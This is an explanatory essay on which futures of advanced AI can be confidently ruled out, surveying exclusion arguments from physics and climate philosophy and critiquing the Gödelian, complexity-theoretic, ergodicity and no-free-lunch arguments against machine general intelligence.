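# What Can Be Confidently Ruled Out About the Future of Advanced AI

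## What it means to rule out a future of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought. Most writing about its future consists of forecasts, which pick out one future or one event in it, such as a company having an AI system by 2030 that can do any job a remote office worker does. Ruling out a future means denying a whole class of futures at once. For example, someone might claim that no company will train an AI system before 2030 with a million times the computing power used to train today's largest, because nobody can build the chip factories and power stations in time. A person can be sure of that claim without having any opinion on whether AI will be able to do a remote office worker's job by then.

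A trajectory is a course that AI development and its effects could take over time. An exclusion is a claim, supported by an argument, that a whole class of trajectories will not happen. It holds as long as nothing in that class occurs, whereas a forecast fails if the event comes late or in another form. But an exclusion also tells people less. Someone who accepts the claim about the factories still has to allow for a thousandfold increase, stagnation, or a new method that needs far less computing power.

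Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Some writers define it as matching an ordinary adult, others as matching experts, and others by the economic value of the work it can do, so a claim that AGI is impossible can be true under one definition and false under another. Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is AI progress that speeds up because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. It is the main practical reason to care which futures can be ruled out, because people would waste effort on safety plans for impossible futures and have no plan for a future they wrongly ruled out.

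### Four grounds for an exclusion

Mathematical proof is the strictest ground for ruling something out. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines the no-go theorems of physics as formal arguments that certain assumptions cannot all hold together with the predictions of a theory. Such a theorem excludes a combination of assumptions, so anyone who wants the forbidden result can look for one to give up. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) draws this lesson from Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of merging individual rankings into one group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. A public agency that still needs a group ranking can relax a condition or change its goal, and much of the later theory of collective choice grew out of doing so.

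AI has theorems of this kind too. Alan Turing proved the most famous one, that no single program can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such results, argues that they are worth collecting even while nobody knows how to build AGI or make it safe, because they narrow the space researchers have to search.

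A proof can also exclude less than its users suppose. By the 1960s physicists had several theorems that supposedly ruled out "hidden variables", unobserved facts that would complete the quantum description of nature. *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) recounts that John Bell began the paper proving his own theorem by explaining why the earlier results fell far short of that. Experts had missed the problem for years, though *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2019) calls the general point "rather trivial": nobody should accept a conclusion deduced from wrong, ill-defined or circular assumptions.

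Physical laws rule out some abilities for machines of any design. No signal travels faster than light, so no computer can get data from the far side of the planet sooner than light could carry it. The weakest step in such an argument is usually the inference from the law to the ability that people care about. For example, a law may set the minimum energy or time for one operation, but a future system may need fewer operations. The physicist Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, goes further and argues that nobody can settle what is ultimately possible in physics, because nobody can tell which kind of obstacle a stalled line of research has met.

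Most claims that AI will not pass some numerical threshold by a given year rest on a trend or a model. A forecaster projects how many chips factories will make, or models how research effort improves AI systems, and concludes that a certain rate of progress is out of reach. These exclusions are conditional because each holds only while a named assumption holds. A war or an invention can break an industrial trend without violating any law of nature.

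Finally, a counterexample rules out futures in which AI never does a particular thing. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, it disproved the claim that no machine would ever do so. A claim that AI will never do something covers every system at every time, so one success by one system disproves it permanently, even if a hundred other systems fail at the same task.

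A missed deadline does not rule out a future development. Suppose somebody predicted in 2015 that cars would drive themselves everywhere by 2020. By the first day of 2021 that prediction had been refuted, but the claim that cars will drive themselves everywhere some day had not, because no finite wait can contradict it. If the forecaster derived the date from a trend, the miss shows that the trend or the derivation was wrong, so the next date from the same method deserves less trust. Showing that something will never happen requires a theorem, a physical law, or something close to one.

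### Which futures count as possible

Ruling out futures requires a list of candidates, and philosophers of climate science have argued for years over what belongs on such a list. The philosopher Gregor Betz framed the dispute as a choice between two principles (summarised in Curry 2010). Under modal inductivism, a statement about the future counts as possible only if someone can positively infer it from background knowledge. Under modal falsificationism, any scenario, even an invented one, counts as possible until it is shown to be incompatible with background knowledge. The second approach therefore involves thinking up as many futures as possible, then testing them to see which to discard.

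In practice, an inductivist lists a future as possible only after someone shows that it could happen, whereas a falsificationist puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to rule it out.

Betz attacked inductivism first. *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises* calls it "severely flawed" and finds it in the third report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The clearest case is sea level. According to Betz (2016), *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, the IPCC in 2001 took its range of possible sea-level rise entirely from model simulations, although the models were known to lack a key process, the melting of the polar ice sheets. It therefore overlooked higher rises, which nobody had shown to be impossible. Betz calls this the verificationist fallacy, which means treating as impossible whatever has not been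 shown to be possible. The IPCC has since added robust upper bounds to its model projections. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI by listing the futures to which present methods visibly lead and dismissing everything else as science fiction.

Falsificationism has the opposite problem, since it admits any scenario we don't know enough to refute. In *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009), Betz conceded that, by this standard, climate science could find no robust upper bound on future warming. He kept the standard and concluded that governments should cut emissions even more drastically than was then proposed. A critic could equally conclude that a standard that excludes so little is a poor guide to action.

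Falsificationism also doesn't prevent its users from excluding too much. Betz argues that researchers can't infer that an event is impossible from having refuted every hypothesis they know of under which it would happen, because they may not have thought of all the hypotheses. His example is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory in Geneva. Before it opened, some people feared that it would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. The official safety group answered that no consistent physical scenario allows such black holes both to last and to absorb matter. Betz thinks the LHC is presumably safe, but the inference still fails because there may be a dangerous scenario that nobody has described yet.

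In *Varieties of Possibility* (2009) and *What's the worst case?* (2010), Betz argues that the dilemma of choosing between the principles disappears once scientists report different kinds of possibility separately instead of using a single label. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* defines these kinds. A possibility is verified when someone has shown that it is consistent with background knowledge, and falsified when someone has shown that it is false given that knowledge. A third group contains futures that people have described but nobody has verified or falsified. For AI, this group is by far the largest. Betz also wants policymakers to anticipate surprises, which are futures nobody has yet described. He acknowledges that standard rules of rational decision may not apply to possibilities sorted this way.

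Joel Katzav, another philosopher of climate science, agrees with Betz that scientists should often report possibilities instead of probabilities, but finds both of the usual tests for possibility unworkable. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav first considers the permissive definition, which counts something as possible if nothing known excludes it. He imagines a six-year-old who wonders whether the child next door hacked an offline computer game while the computer was switched off. Nothing the six-year-old knows excludes this, so it counts as possible. Reasoning from such possibilities is hopeless in practice, because there are too many of them and they need not correspond to anything that could really happen. Hopster, writing about future changes in human values, similarly requires scenarios to pass some test of plausibility, and notes that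 people have said little about what that test should be.

Katzav (2023) argues in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* that Betz's demand for consistency with everything known is too strict, because even the most thorough climate study can check a prediction against only part of what is known. He proposes an intermediate standard, under which a future is possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximately correct knowledge of the domain's basic circumstances and basic laws or mechanisms. His example is the idea that human emissions will delay the next ice age. Very simple models had suggested such a delay, but he says climate scientists treated it as a real possibility only once models that captured the climate system's basic structure produced it.

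Katzav's test is attractive, but it fits AI poorly. Nobody has an approximately correct account of how a system far more capable than humans would behave, so many scenarios about superintelligence would fail the test. Those failures would reflect people's ignorance and would not rule the scenarios out.

In *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, Dethier (2023) rejects the view that climate models show only what is possible. He grants that every climate model contains false assumptions, but replies that every model in science does. He argues that speaking only of possibilities understates what scientists know, just as giving precise probabilities can overstate it. His example is attribution studies, which estimate how much of past warming came from greenhouse gases and rely on climate models for the pattern of warming that each cause would leave. If the models showed only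 what might be true, these studies could conclude only that humans might have contributed, which is far weaker than the evidence warrants.

Katzav replies that he objects because scientists often cannot tell what a model's past successes imply for the predictions in doubt, not because models make false assumptions. Around 2010, the leading climate models could simulate a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, only when scientists added about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of what had caused past collapses. When all the models share a defect, their agreement is not evidence that they are right. Katzav's argument is the stronger one here, though Dethier's case for probabilities holds wherever a model can be checked against a record. Parts of AI forecasting have such a record, but forecasts of the arrival of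 superintelligence do not.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

An exclusion can rest on an impressive argument that contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out what follows for very small probabilities. Let X be the event, such as a catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument against it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

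where P(X|A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound and P(X|not A) its probability if the argument is flawed. A safety report supplies only P(X|A). People who quote that figure as the chance of disaster have silently set P(A) to one.

Suppose a report puts the chance of X at one in a billion if its argument is sound. Suppose also that the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that X has a 10% chance if it is. Then

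P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.99) + (0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand, a million times the report's figure. Almost all of that comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues use gentler numbers in their own illustration, one in a thousand for the flaw and one in a thousand for X given the flaw, and still arrive at just over one in a million. The formula applies equally to a report that declares X impossible. In that case P(X|A) is zero, and P(X) can be well above it.

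To estimate how often serious arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues start from retractions in biomedical journals. One statistical estimate is that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so 1% is a reasonable starting figure, though error rates surely differ between fields.

They also distinguish three ways an argument can go wrong. The background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may leave something out, or someone may make a mistake in the calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, which in effect ruled out an older Earth, but no one at the time knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model neglected the contribution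 of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. The distinction matters for ruling out AI futures because each kind of error needs a different remedy. Checking a proof by computer nearly eliminates calculation errors but doesn't show that the mathematical model matches a real machine.

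*Probing the Improbable* uses the safety of particle colliders as its test case. An influential analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State put the risk of creating a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year of operation. That argument had around 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing a flaw, which is over a million times the risk it was meant to bound.

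The collider's safety case did contain a flaw. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still here. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody could be alive to observe a planet that had not survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The correction strengthened the original conclusion, but by then the collider had been running for five years with a flawed safety argument. The episode supports the claim that experts overlook flaws, but not the further claim that finding a flaw makes the disaster likely.

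The main analysis of black holes at the LHC found no significant risk but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, spoke in a talk of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a tolerable level of risk. If society accepted 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster given a flaw in the safety argument times the chance of such a flaw, P(X|not A) P(not A), would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument that would justify a figure that low. They asked for further analysis and did not call the machine dangerous. Their calculation depends on P(X|not A), and they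 acknowledge that nobody has much idea of its right value.

Critics also challenge that number. They argue that if a possible flaw is enough to raise the odds of destroying the world, the same reasoning seems to forbid dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism links dropping a pencil to the end of the world, so *not* dropping it looks just as risky and the two risks cancel. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes a related point with a lottery of a billion players. The draw may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so Bob's chance stays at one in a billion.

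In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes people who worry about the far future for defending bold claims by giving them a probability of 1% without new evidence, then relying on the enormous stakes to make them matter. He argues that anyone could do the same for an absurd claim, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he would happily put the probability of that future below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the people he criticizes, replied that the two of them disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as the default. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the charge for AI in particular by saying that the probabilities of disaster people claim there are "very far from tiny".

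Thorstad's warning is right about the carols. If we replace the 10% in the worked example with 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the formula again gives a P(X) of about one in a billion. Doubt about an argument raises the probability only of things that were already somewhat plausible before the argument was made. For AI catastrophes, the dispute is over whether they meet that condition, and people's stated probabilities cannot settle it because the critics dispute those too.

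Adding a second argument helps more than refining the first. If two arguments against X each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. With the same 10% chance of X if both fail, P(X) drops from one in a thousand to one in 100,000. The gain disappears if both arguments depend on the same assumption.

### Three questions for any exclusion

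A claim that rules out some future of AI depends on assumptions, excludes specific outcomes, and leaves others open. For example, someone might claim that no company will train a system before 2030 with a million times the computing power of today's largest training run. This claim rests on the assumptions that chip factories and power stations take years to build and that no invention will shorten those years by much. It excludes only training runs of at least that size before 2030. It leaves open AGI from a much smaller run, a run of that size in 2040, and any harm that existing systems can already do.

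## Arguments that machines cannot reach general intelligence

Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether any machine could have the full range of human cognitive abilities. A sound proof that no machine could would rule out AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion together. The four main arguments for this impossibility start from Gödel's theorem about arithmetic, a result about the difficulty of learning from examples, the mathematics of unpredictable systems, and a theorem about averages over all possible problems.

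All four arguments must be consistent with the fact that people exist. A human brain is a physical object that weighs less than two kilograms, and evolution produced it without a plan or a designer. The laws of nature therefore allow general intelligence to exist and to arise through an unplanned process. If an argument against intelligent machines would apply equally well to brains or evolution, it contains a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet.

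The existence of brains refutes the claim that general intelligence is impossible, but it does not show that engineers can build it in a machine. Brains might depend on physical processes that a digital computer cannot reproduce, and engineers might lack the time and money to do what evolution did over billions of years. Nor does evolution's single success show how likely general intelligence was to evolve, because any beings who ask the question must live on a planet where it did.

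### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

A formal system is a fixed list of starting assumptions, called axioms, and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its denial from it. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that in every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic, some truths about whole numbers cannot be proved.

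For any such system, Gödel constructed a formula of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If the system did contain a proof of G, anyone could check that proof within the system, which would amount to proving that G is false. The system would then be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, so G is true.

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine can do everything a mind can do. A machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation, so with enough paper, somebody could write out everything it does as derivations in a formal system. The truths of arithmetic that the machine can produce would be the theorems of that system. The system has a formula G that the machine can never produce as true, but a person who follows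 Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.

Lucas argued that adding G to the machine's axioms does not repair it, because the result is a different machine with a different formula that it cannot prove. The same is true of a machine that keeps adding such formulas without end, because its procedure for adding them follows a finite rule. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent must name one definite machine and Lucas then finds its defect. Alan Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who defeats one machine in this way has not defeated all machines at once. Lucas answered that he was claiming only that no single machine is equivalent to a mind, not that minds are superior, and he admitted that the question on which the machine fails is trivial.

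The argument fails at the step where the person "sees" that G is true. Gödel proved that G is true *if* the system is consistent. A reasonably strong formal system can derive the same conditional about itself, so the person does not yet have an advantage over the machine. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and watching a machine behave sensibly for years does not show that it will never contradict itself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960. It is most damaging when the machine is supposed to be a model of the person's own mind, because the person then has to know that their own reasoning is consistent.

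Putnam had raised this difficulty with Lucas, suggesting that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that human contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine, and that people withdraw a claim when they notice the conflict. In a truly inconsistent system, by contrast, every statement is provable. He also held that people are entitled to assert their own consistency on informal grounds, and must assume it to think at all.

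But assuming something is different from knowing it. As Lucas pointed out, mathematicians relied on an intuitive theory of sets until they found contradictions in it. And if informal grounds are good enough for a person, an engineer can build a machine that relies on them too. Lucas would reply that the machine's rules for weighing such grounds form a larger formal system with its own G. He would be right, but anyone who claims to see that the new G is true must first know that the larger system is consistent, which raises the same problem.

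The physicist Roger Penrose later extended the argument. Krajewski (2020) finds that Penrose implicitly relies on an additional premise, but holds that Gödel's theorems do imply that we cannot prove that we are consistent and cannot fully describe our notion of a natural number (a counting number). Raatikainen also considers the arguments flawed, and lists Putnam, George Boolos, Martin Davis, Solomon Feferman and Stewart Shapiro among those who have argued the same.

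Koellner (2018) frames the question as whether the mathematical output of an *idealised* human mind could exceed that of any machine. Real people forget things and die, and none could read through the formula G written out for a system as complicated as a modern AI model. An AI system that matched real people would therefore not need the ability that Lucas says machines lack.

Lucas's argument can be right only if brains do something that no computer can simulate. If a computer could simulate a brain exactly, the brain would have its own G, and the person would be no better off than a machine. Penrose accepts this consequence. According to *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), he allows that human thought may be a computation in some sense, but not one equivalent to anything an ordinary computer does. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed a quantum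 process in the brain to explain how this could happen. Nobody has shown that the brain works this way. If it does, engineers could in principle build devices that use the same physics.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* states that if Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. Lucas himself was more cautious. He allowed that somebody might one day build a system so complicated that nobody could predict it from its parts, and that it might answer Gödel's question correctly. He would then call it a mind and deny that it was a machine. People could then create minds in two ways, by having children and by constructing "very, very complicated systems" of electrical parts. Accepting Lucas's whole argument therefore gives no reason to rule out artificial general intelligence,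 only a reason not to call it a machine.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

A newer argument comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. For many other problems, the time taken by every known method grows exponentially, so even moderately large cases are impractical to solve. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

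In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists announced a proof that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable in this sense. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer named Dr. Ingenia who has perfect data on human behaviour and free use of any learning method, present or future. The data consist of pairs, each with a situation and something a human might do in it. The engineer's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

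Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of blind guessing. If there are four possible behaviours and a human would show only one, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The program has to beat blind guessing by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one divided by a fixed power of n. The engineer doesn't have to find such a program every time, because a similarly small chance of finding one is enough.

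The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem already known to be hard, called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, a source produces examples, each of which pairs a string of digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts the single digit perfectly, or no short program beats a coin toss by more than a vanishing amount. The problem is to tell which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved it intractable, given standard assumptions.

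Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Someone could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each single digit as a behaviour, then run it several times, test the resulting programs on fresh examples and keep the best one. If that program clearly beats chance, a perfect predictor exists. If it doesn't, then with high probability none exists. This procedure is fast, so it would contradict Hirahara's result. The conclusion that no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists is called the Ingenia Theorem.

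Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from it that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that existing systems are "decoys" that behave differently from people in exponentially many situations. They extend the claim to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that engineers cannot build a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

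Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to the proof's assumptions about the data. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the examples may come from any source that a fast program can generate, including one that scrambles its output with cryptography. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from *every* such source. A method that learned only from human behaviour might fail completely on the Perfect-vs-Chance examples, in which case there would be no contradiction. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, a person's chess moves nearly always obey the rules. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn from examples, but that doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them.

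To show the gap, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the correct labels for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics does not change, so the proof would also show that computers cannot learn to label those photographs, which they learned to do in 2012. The same substitution would imply that no computer can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, a task that only requires averaging the brightness of the pixels.

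Van Rooij and colleagues made their engineer's task easier by providing perfect data and a very low pass mark, but they also made it harder by demanding a method that copes with arbitrary data. The real task is therefore not necessarily harder than theirs, though they might answer that it must be, given those two concessions.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like" behaviour, and nobody has one. It would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in preferences of learning systems. The designers of the network that first did well on ImageNet gave it a structure suited to natural images, which is much of the reason it learned to classify them. Guerzhoy grants that the published proof does not depend on ignoring such biases, but a proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would have to show that no bias suits it.

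One possible repair relies on the fact that people with pen and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, including ones that encrypt messages, so some records of human behaviour would be impossible to learn. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become easy if the records include the written working. If they leave out a secret key, nobody can predict the encrypted message, including another human, but that isn't an interesting failure. He concludes only that nobody has proved that machine learning can't produce AGI, and doesn't claim to have shown that it can.

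Evolution is a further difficulty for the theorem's broad interpretation. In his 2026 taxonomy, Guerzhoy supposes that producing beings with human-level language is intractable if P ≠ NP. Since such beings evolved on Earth, either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event occurred. He finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe that such an event occurred. A simpler explanation is that the task was not intractable. A problem that is intractable in the worst case can still have many easy cases, and evolution may have faced one of them.

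Some psychologists explain fast human thinking by saying that people evolved good shortcuts. Members of van Rooij's group had already challenged this explanation. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, reply that it only moves the intractable problem from the thinker to evolution. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* reports that fitting a set of shortcuts to an environment is itself intractable, even if the shortcuts evolve along with the environment. These results fairly challenge anyone who treats evolution as a complete explanation. But people exist, so unless that was a fluke, the problems in the proofs must be more general than the one evolution solved.

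A defender of the theorem could correctly reply that evolution never had to imitate human beings from records of their behaviour. This answers the objection, but it also means that the theorem does not apply to AI systems that acquire human abilities without copying human behaviour. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov at chess by examining millions of positions a second, which no human player does.

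### Systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI researcher, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, have argued since 2022 that AGI is mathematically impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) restates and defends their argument. They reason that computers run algorithms, and that algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence, they argue, comes from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings, and mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no algorithm can reproduce human intelligence, however fast the computer.

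They explain why complex systems resist modelling with the concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. They illustrate the opposite with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is

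½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical growth factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, which is a loss of about 5%.

The difference becomes enormous over time. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the expected average is about $13,000, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses ends with about 52 cents. A few very lucky players account for the high average, so someone who knew only that average would badly misjudge what would happen to any one player.

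Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A system's good results on past examples support a prediction about its future results only if the future examples come from the same source. In their view, human life never meets this condition because conversations and environments keep changing in ways that past data doesn't capture, so training on that data can't guarantee that a system will cope with future situations.

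Landgrebe and Smith's premise about guarantees is sound, but their conclusion doesn't follow, because a system without a guarantee of success may still succeed. The gamble also shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model, since a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge this but say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack recurring patterns. Their argument therefore depends on the absence of useful patterns, which non-ergodicity alone does not establish. They also apply the claim to all organisms and all of inanimate nature, although engineers have long used partial models of nature to build working aircraft and bridges.

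In the essay, Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical objections. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They correctly reply that this theorem shows that suitable settings for the network exist, not that training will find them, and that it presupposes a fixed function to approximate. The second is that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, and therefore a brain. They reply that this principle is unproven, and that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles in a brain. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one brain's course through life and would not predict its open environment.

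They concede more than they intend in that last reply. No human brain can predict its open environment either. A perfect simulation of a brain would hold conversations and adapt to surprises as well as the original, so it would be AGI. The measurement problem is a serious obstacle to copying a particular brain, but it matters only if machines have to copy brains to match them.

There is little reason to think that a machine must work the way a brain does to have the same abilities. Van Rooij and colleagues, who are critics of AGI, point out that many different algorithms can put a list in order, and that brains, computers, water pipes or a group of people can carry them out. They use this example to warn scientists against inferring how a brain works from what it does, but it also shows that two devices can share an ability without sharing a mechanism. The brain's origin supports the same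 conclusion, since evolution produced intelligence without a mathematical model of it.

Landgrebe and Smith maintain that human cognition needs the whole system, and point out that drugs and psychiatric illness can disrupt thinking by disturbing only part of it. This shows that a brain needs its parts, but not that a device with a different design would need the same ones, any more than an injured bird shows that aircraft need feathers. A critic of machine intelligence could still say that sorting is a fixed task and open-ended conversation is not. That difference is real, but no theorem settles in advance whether machines can handle open-ended conversation. Answering that question requires evidence about what they can do in changing conditions.

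Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they treat the mind as physical. They also write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. By their own account, then, a physical system can cope with a world that mathematics cannot fully describe, and evolution, which has no foresight, produced that system. They would need to show why people could never build another one, and the claim that nobody can write down an adequate model of the brain does not show this.

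Much of the essay concerns benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on one of them, SWE-bench Verified, in which AI systems fix problems in real software. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the answers from memory. Memorised answers inflate a system's score, while tests that reject correct solutions, as some of these did, lower it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed tests cannot prove their impossibility claim. But they also predict that AI systems will fail on material that differs from their training data, and the new mathematical theorems that AI systems have proved already count against this prediction.

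### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, seem to directly refute general intelligence. According to *Impossibility Results in AI*, all methods of learning from examples perform equally well on average when every possible problem is equally likely. A critic can therefore argue that a general-purpose intelligence, one that learns well whatever the problem, cannot exist.

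A small case shows why the theorem is true. Suppose a sequence consists of four digits, each 0 or 1, and all 16 possible sequences are equally likely. A learner sees 1, 1, 1 and has to guess the last digit. Two of the 16 sequences begin this way, one ending in 1 and the other in 0, so guessing 1 because of the pattern is right half the time, and so is guessing 0 or tossing a coin. The same holds for longer sequences and for any other digits the learner has seen, because every prediction is right in half of the possible continuations.

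The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that all problems are equally likely. Almost all possible sequences are patternless. Of all sequences of 1,000 binary digits, fewer than one in 1,000 have a description more than ten digits shorter than the sequence itself. A world made of patternless sequences would lack the seasons, grammar and laws of physics that the actual world has, and a learner that expects such patterns will do better in the actual world than one that doesn't. *Impossibility Results in AI* notes that "free lunches" reappear once the problems have more structure.

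The no-free-lunch theorems rule out only a learner that outperforms every other when averaged over all possible problems. They do not rule out AGI, just as they do not rule out human intelligence. Averaged over all possible problems, a human scientist predicts no better than a coin toss, and evolution finds good designs no faster than random search. People can still learn languages and build telescopes because they need to succeed only on the problems that arise in this world. AGI, as a system with roughly the range of human abilities, would need no more than that.

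### Narrower limits that survive

These failures don't affect the theorems themselves, and some of the theorems do place permanent limits on machines. No computer will ever decide every mathematical question. Whether a given program will eventually stop can be expressed as a statement about whole numbers, so a machine that could correctly decide all such statements could also decide which programs stop, which Turing proved impossible. The logician Henry Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do, which has consequences for proving an AI system safe.

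This limit applies to any computer in Turing's sense, including quantum computers. It might not apply to a device that used physics no computer can simulate, as Penrose believes the brain does. It does not rule out a machine that answers every question human mathematicians will ever ask, because it might be able to decide all of them. It also does not rule out a machine that sometimes gives up, as human mathematicians do.

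The mathematics behind the Ingenia Theorem also shows that if no fast method can solve NP-hard problems, even by making random choices, then no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can generate. In particular, if a code is truly secure, no AI system, however intelligent, will learn to predict its output from examples. A superintelligence might still steal the key, or find a flaw in a code that people wrongly believed to be secure.

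## Mathematical limits on proving an AI system safe

An AI system is a computer program, so proving it safe means proving something about what a program will do. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no single method can answer questions of this kind for every program. The theorems behind this result are beyond dispute, but they do not establish the stronger conclusions some researchers draw, that nobody will ever be able to guarantee the safety of advanced AI or even that alignment is impossible.

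### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers stops almost at once, whereas one that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches a negative number never stops. The halting problem is to determine, from a program's code and input, whether it will ever stop. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program still running after a year might stop later.

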